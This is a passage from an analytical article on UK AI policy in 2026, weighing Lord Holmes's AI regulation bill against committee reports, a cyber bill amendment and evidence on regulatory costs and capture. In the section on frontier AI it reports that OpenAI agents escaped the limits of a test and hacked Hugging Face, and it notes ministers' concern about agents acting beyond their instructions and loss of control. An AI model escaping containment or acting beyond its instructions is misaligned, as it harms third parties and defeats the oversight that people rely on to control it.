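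On 16 July a minister told the Lords that the government would "legislate where we need to" and preferred rules suited to each context. Holmes asked whether an AI bill would bring more clarity, consistency and coherence. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that ministers would always look for gaps in the law and act if necessary. Clause 1 of Holmes's bill would make looking for such gaps one of the Authority's main jobs.

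### A new government and a clause in a cyber bill

Andy Burnham became prime minister that month and broke up DSIT. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, responsibility for AI went to the Cabinet Office, under a more senior AI minister, and cyber security went to the culture department. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that, within days, an urgent question in the Lords put the new government under pressure to explain its strategy and funding for AI and science.

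The change weakens Camrose's case for a non-statutory central function. He wanted to keep the function inside DSIT while it proved itself, but two years later DSIT no longer existed. A prime minister can move or close a team of civil servants without Parliament's approval, whereas closing Holmes's Authority would have required a vote in each House.

Kanishka Narayan, the new minister for AI, has said that he will not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". But he sounded more worried in his written statement of 12 October 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, than Lloyd did in the June speech. Narayan (2026) told MPs that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could cause serious incidents by acting beyond their instructions. He also said that the country "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own products. Baroness Twycross, by then a Cabinet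 Office minister, made the same statement in the Lords.

Most of the measures needed no legislation. The government would draw up plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. It would also extend a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in public-sector software, after two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 weaknesses in 18 departments. An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance would report directly to the prime minister. Narayan also said that ministers had been working with AI companies and the US government to keep AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models, and that AISI was now testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

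Ministers had to work to keep this access, which suggests that AISI still depends heavily on companies' goodwill to let its testers in. That dependence is awkward if the government cannot rely on companies to judge their own risks. The statement proposed no general power to require access, and no measures on hiring, loans or benefits, the everyday decisions that Holmes talks about most.

The one legislative measure concerned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill already in the Lords. It extends existing network security rules for services such as health, energy and drinking water. It adds large data centres, companies that control big flows of electricity to smart appliances, and medium and large firms that run other organisations' IT to those covered, as a minister explained in a July debate published by Westminster Brief. Narayan said he was considering how the bill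 could deal with AI cyber attacks and loss of control, for instance by having organisations report near misses and share lessons from incidents. Ministers were separately exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026).

The government tabled its AI amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose much as Narayan had, as helping the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gives a far more alarming account, in which the government would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require them to test their own models, and could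 sanction those that did not comply.

The two accounts can both be right, since a government that wants to understand incidents may well want powers to inspect and test. They differ most on whom the clause would cover. The bill targets essential services and their suppliers, and does not mention AI companies as a group. Smith argues that an AI developer could still be covered as a critical supplier, wherever it was based, if an energy company or a data centre used its model. This worries her because Britain depends on American and Chinese models and needs quick access to new ones.

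If Smith is right, a cyber security bill would give Labour binding powers over some of the companies its 2024 pledge covered. The powers would be narrower than the pledge, because they would depend on who uses a model and would concern the security of essential services. They would also do very little of what Holmes proposed. The clause would not help a graduate whom an automated system had rejected for a job, or a photographer whose pictures a company had used for training.

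Smith also objected to the speed of the process. She expected the debate on Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine the clause, which ministers had introduced at the last main stage for amendments. The Commons must agree to any changes the Lords make to a bill, but MPs often have little time to discuss them. Holmes's bill, by contrast, had a full debate on its principles in 2024, when it had almost no chance of becoming law.

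When Smith wrote on 24 October, the clause was still a proposed amendment. Passing it would not settle what AI companies have to do, because the government planned to consult industry and make secondary legislation afterwards. Holmes's bill would also have left this work to ministers.

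## Where the two sides disagree and what the evidence shows

Holmes and the ministers who opposed his bill argued mostly from principle, because there was little evidence in 2024. By late 2026, two parliamentary committees had reported on the state of UK law, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, had counted how often companies held back new models from Europe.

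### Do existing regulators leave gaps?

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called the law on AI "patchy and confused" in September 2026, after an inquiry that lasted over a year. It had received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. Its examples of harm include software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people.

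Holmes complains mainly about a lack of coordination, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights found a deeper problem in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). It said that existing laws apply mostly when an organisation uses an AI system, and that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to that organisation, which is often poorer and worse placed to spot a fault. It also said that regulators have no power to test a system before its release or to block it. These findings are awkward for ministers, who want to regulate AI at the point of use, because the organisation using a system may be the party that understands it least.

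Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 UK regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it. Regulators told the committee in February 2026 that they needed more money and closer cooperation, and that statutory powers alone would not solve the problem. Holmes's Authority could help with cooperation, but it would not increase regulators' funding, and those with too few staff would not get much more done at its request.

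The committee made 20 formal recommendations, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. It wants a dedicated AI bill and a single independent regulator that could take systems off the market. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them, and every company in the supply chain would have to carry out due diligence on them. The law would ban some uses of AI, such as inferring people's emotions. It would also ban developing very powerful AI that risks widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control.

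Holmes had assured peers that he did not want a huge regulator, and his bill contains none of these powers. So the report supports his view that there are gaps in the law, while implying that his Authority would be too weak to close them. The evidence that the gaps exist is stronger than the evidence on how often they leave people unprotected. Many people never learn that AI was involved in a decision about them, so nobody can count the cases properly.

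The government's response was due on 14 November, but *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group on 1 December, complains that ministers had still not issued one. In a September letter to a different committee, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was examining the existing framework and keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

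Baroness Lloyd had come closer to an answer in June, when Holmes asked her about fields with no competent regulator. She replied that regulation always involves balancing consistency and context, and that consistency is not always the first priority, according to Parallel Parliament. That is a fair response to his demand for a "guiding mind", but it doesn't address the fields that have no regulator to supply the context.

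### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a woman who took two years off to look after a child applies to be an office manager. The employer's AI screening tool marks down applicants with gaps in their employment and rejects her. She receives a short email that does not mention AI.

The Equality Act 2010 already applies to recruitment. Women are more likely than men to have taken time off for children, so the sift may indirectly discriminate on grounds of sex, and the employer would have to show that the rule was a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. But the applicant must first give the employment tribunal facts from which it could conclude that discrimination took place. She doesn't know that the sift exists or how it treats career gaps, so she has almost no way to start a claim.

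The UK GDPR, the main data protection law, should help with this. If no person was meaningfully involved in the decision, the employer must give her information about it and let her put her side, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. But if a recruiter glanced at a ranked list and clicked "reject" on the bottom half, the employer could say that a person made the decision. If that involvement counted as meaningful, these safeguards would not apply. The joint committee argued that having a human in the loop is not enough by itself, and wants the rules strengthened.

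She could also ask the employer for the personal data it holds on her, which might include her score, or complain to the Information Commissioner's Office. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can also enforce the Equality Act 2010. Holmes is right that no regulator supervises recruitment as an industry, but these two have powers over parts of it. Her main difficulty is finding out that she has grounds for a complaint.

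Under Holmes's bill, her best hope would be the AI officer that regulations under clause 4 would require. A good officer might notice the problem with career gaps and fix it before she applied. An auditor under clause 5 might also notice it, but the clause does not require the auditor to publish the findings or send them to her.

If both of them missed it, she would have to rely on the Equality Act, with the same lack of evidence. The bill gives her no new claim, no right to an explanation and no right to compensation. Ministers could fine the employer under regulations, but nothing in the bill would give her any of the money. She might try to sue for a breach of the clause 4 regulations, though courts are reluctant to find a private right to sue in an Act that doesn't mention one.

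The joint committee's proposals would help her more. According to Rijo, organisations using AI that significantly affects people would have to disclose this and give "a full and comprehensible explanation" of the AI's purpose. She would still have to prove discrimination, but she would at least know where to look for evidence.

### Would the bill reach frontier AI?

Clause 7 of Lord Holmes's bill includes large language models in its definition of AI, so the bill as written covers the most capable models. In evidence on the UK Parliament website, one witness said the government had described the subject of Labour's promised bill as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected that bill to be too narrow to deal with systems like ChatGPT.

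*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. These gaps are a good test of whether Holmes's bill would do any better, and the table compares them with the clauses of the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*. "Possible by regulations" means that clause 4 or 5 requires ministers to make rules on at least part of the subject.

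| Gap the committee found | Status in the bill | What the bill provides |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Absent | The Authority assesses risks, but nobody has to set a limit |
| Statutory access to models | Possible by regulations, in part | Accredited auditors could examine a developer's systems; AISI gets no access |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Possible by regulations | The same audits could check a company's claims |
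| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Possible by regulations, in part | An AI officer would have to ensure that the business uses AI safely; no rules on containment |
| Safety evidence before release | Absent | A principle says businesses should test AI, but it binds only the Authority |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Absent | None |
| Power to restrict or halt a model | Absent | None |
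| Safeguards for irreversible release | Absent | None |
| Liability and redress | Absent | Redress appears only as a principle |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Absent | None |

The bill covers none of the ten gaps directly. Its best contribution is audits, which could give independent experts a legal right to examine a developer's systems. AISI has no such right. But the bill does not require an audit before release or set out what should happen if the auditor finds something dangerous.

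The bill's lack of incident reporting looks like a serious omission after July 2026, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the case to Narayan in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked what reporting requirements existed for such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Holmes's bill, as drafted, would not have required OpenAI to report the incident to the Authority.

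The Authority would also have no express power to order a company to withdraw a model, even if its own risk assessment concluded that the model could help someone attack the water supply. It could tell ministers and other regulators about the risk. Ministers could try to add a duty to report incidents, because clause 4 lets them change the duties of AI officers by regulations. A company might challenge this, since courts tend to read powers to amend Acts narrowly.

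A further difficulty for any UK law on frontier AI is that American and Chinese companies develop most of the advanced models. The Commons committee describes these companies as beyond the UK's jurisdiction, so it wants an international convention as well as domestic legislation. Holmes's bill has rules for "any person involved in training AI" but does not say whether those rules apply to training in California.

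The gaps in the table make it hard to present Holmes's bill as the missing law on frontier AI. It would be unfair to blame him for all of them, since he wrote the bill in 2023 mainly to address everyday decisions, and many of the committee's concerns come from later incidents.

The government has since moved towards some of the committee's positions. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that developers should report incidents rapidly and that independent experts should check how they manage risks. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne 2026) reproduces the exchange. Burnham quoted a letter from AISI, which believed, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. But he offered both measures as the start of an international conversation before the UK's G20 presidency, and did not announce a bill.

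### What regulation costs

Ministers and opposition peers often say that regulation could drive away innovation, and they point to Europe. The best data on one part of this claim comes from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which examines 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared EU and UK release dates with those in the US, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or non-release.

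The researchers found that companies had delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, with about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases in the data mainly to regulation. Most of the regulatory problems came from data protection law, particularly over training on personal data.

The UK had no AI statute during those eight years, so avoiding one did not guarantee prompt access. The UK and EU have broadly similar data protection laws, and the researchers think the EU fared worse because its regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they apply to language models. This suggests that regulators may do less damage when they explain the rules clearly, which is close to what Holmes says about certainty and what ministers say about regulators who know their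 field.

The study cannot show how an AI statute would affect the UK, because its data cover no period when the UK had one. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed models, but the Act's rules on general-purpose AI had applied for only ten months of the data and were not yet enforceable. The reasons for the delays are also uncertain, because companies have an interest in blaming regulators for late products and public sources may repeat their explanations.

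For most users the delays were probably less serious than they look from the percentages. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first, although developers there could use the model through Anthropic's programming interface from the start. In the first five months of 2026, companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. The researchers suggest that US national security policy may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

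John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, nevertheless wants policymakers to consider delays when they design AI rules. Markeviciute (2026), who quotes him in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, adds that stricter copyright rules could make access worse. This matters for Holmes's bill because clause 5 would require consent for all third-party data and intellectual property used in training. If personal data rules have already delayed models, a much wider consent rule could plausibly delay more, especially if ministers chose the opt-in version. The study therefore gives critics a better argument against clause 5 than against the AI Authority.

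Some evidence supports the other side. In the June 2026 debate Lord Clement-Jones said that AI developers and content providers had already signed 274 commercial licensing agreements, so some firms can evidently pay for material. Lord Black, a Conservative who chairs the News Media Association, pointed out that Google had just promised publishers worldwide more control over their work, after the UK's competition regulator imposed rules on its search business. Google's response shows that a large company may prefer to comply rather than leave. It is weaker evidence of how a start-up that cannot afford the licences would respond.

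Regulating too little could also hold back the economy if people distrust AI and avoid it. The Commons committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to UK productivity growth and, like Holmes, argues that the country will not get the full benefit without public trust. Neither has shown how much a statute would increase AI use, and ministers have not costed the alternative. Baroness Uddin asked in June whether they had done a cost-benefit analysis of their fragmented approach, and Lloyd's reply did not mention one.

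### Who would capture the regulator?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Baroness Stowell feared that extensive AI rules would entrench the largest firms. Lord Fairfax, a fellow Conservative, suspected that those firms benefited from delay instead.

Stowell's committee had warned about regulatory capture a month before she spoke against Holmes's bill. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) quotes the committee calling the risk "real and growing". The committee saw a race between companies that keep their models closed and companies that release them openly, with each side seeking rules that would favour it. It told ministers in the House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy.

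Holmes's bill partly supports Stowell's fear. Large developers could afford the records and licences in clause 5 more easily than their smaller rivals. The Authority would have to consider the UK's "international competitiveness", but the bill never mentions competition between companies. It also requires the Authority to consult the AI industry when looking for new trends, though clause 6 balances this by requiring it to consult the public. A duty to consider competition would be easy to add and would answer part of her objection.

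The joint committee's findings on liability give Fairfax's suspicion more support than it had in 2024. If developers can pass the risk of harm on to the businesses that use their systems, they benefit each year that Parliament leaves the law unchanged. Smaller firms often bear that risk, so delay can also entrench large companies.

Companies can also gain influence even when there is no AI regulator to capture. Stowell's committee wanted stronger governance and transparency inside DSIT and the AI Safety Institute, neither of which was a regulator. More recently, Onwurah wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what safeguards were in place.

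Burnham told MPs that his November announcement had come partly from conversations with the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry now thought intervention was necessary. They may well be sincere, and they know more about the risks than almost anyone else. But a company that asks for regulation will naturally prefer rules it can already meet. An independent body with its own experts and published reasons would be better able to notice that preference than ministers in private meetings. Holmes's Authority might become such a body, but the bill does not guarantee its independence.

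### Breadth and later regulations

Critics also object to how Holmes drafted the bill. The Lords committee on delegated powers had objected to how much it left to ministers, and similar doubts about legislating for AI in general came up in the June 2026 debate. Baroness Antrobus, a Labour peer, argued that warfare is poorly suited to cross-sector regulation. Holmes's text has no exemption for defence, so a company making military targeting software would need the same kind of AI officer as a shoe retailer, unless ministers wrote different rules for it.

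Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted a commission like the Warnock committee, which examined the ethics of embryo research in the 1980s, and then a Green Paper and a White Paper. Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat, proposed that a committee of both Houses take evidence on a cross-sector bill before it was introduced. Either process would settle in public many of the questions that Holmes leaves to ministers, such as which businesses need an AI officer and whether consent is opt-in or opt-out. Either would also take years, and Harding warned that doing nothing in the meantime was "really dangerous".

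A bill can reasonably leave detail until later. According to Rijo, the joint committee also prefers an Act that sets broad principles and leaves the details to codes of practice, which officials can update more quickly. But the committee wants the Act itself to contain the main obligations, the levels of risk and the prohibitions, whereas Holmes's bill leaves most of the obligations, as well as the detail, to regulations.
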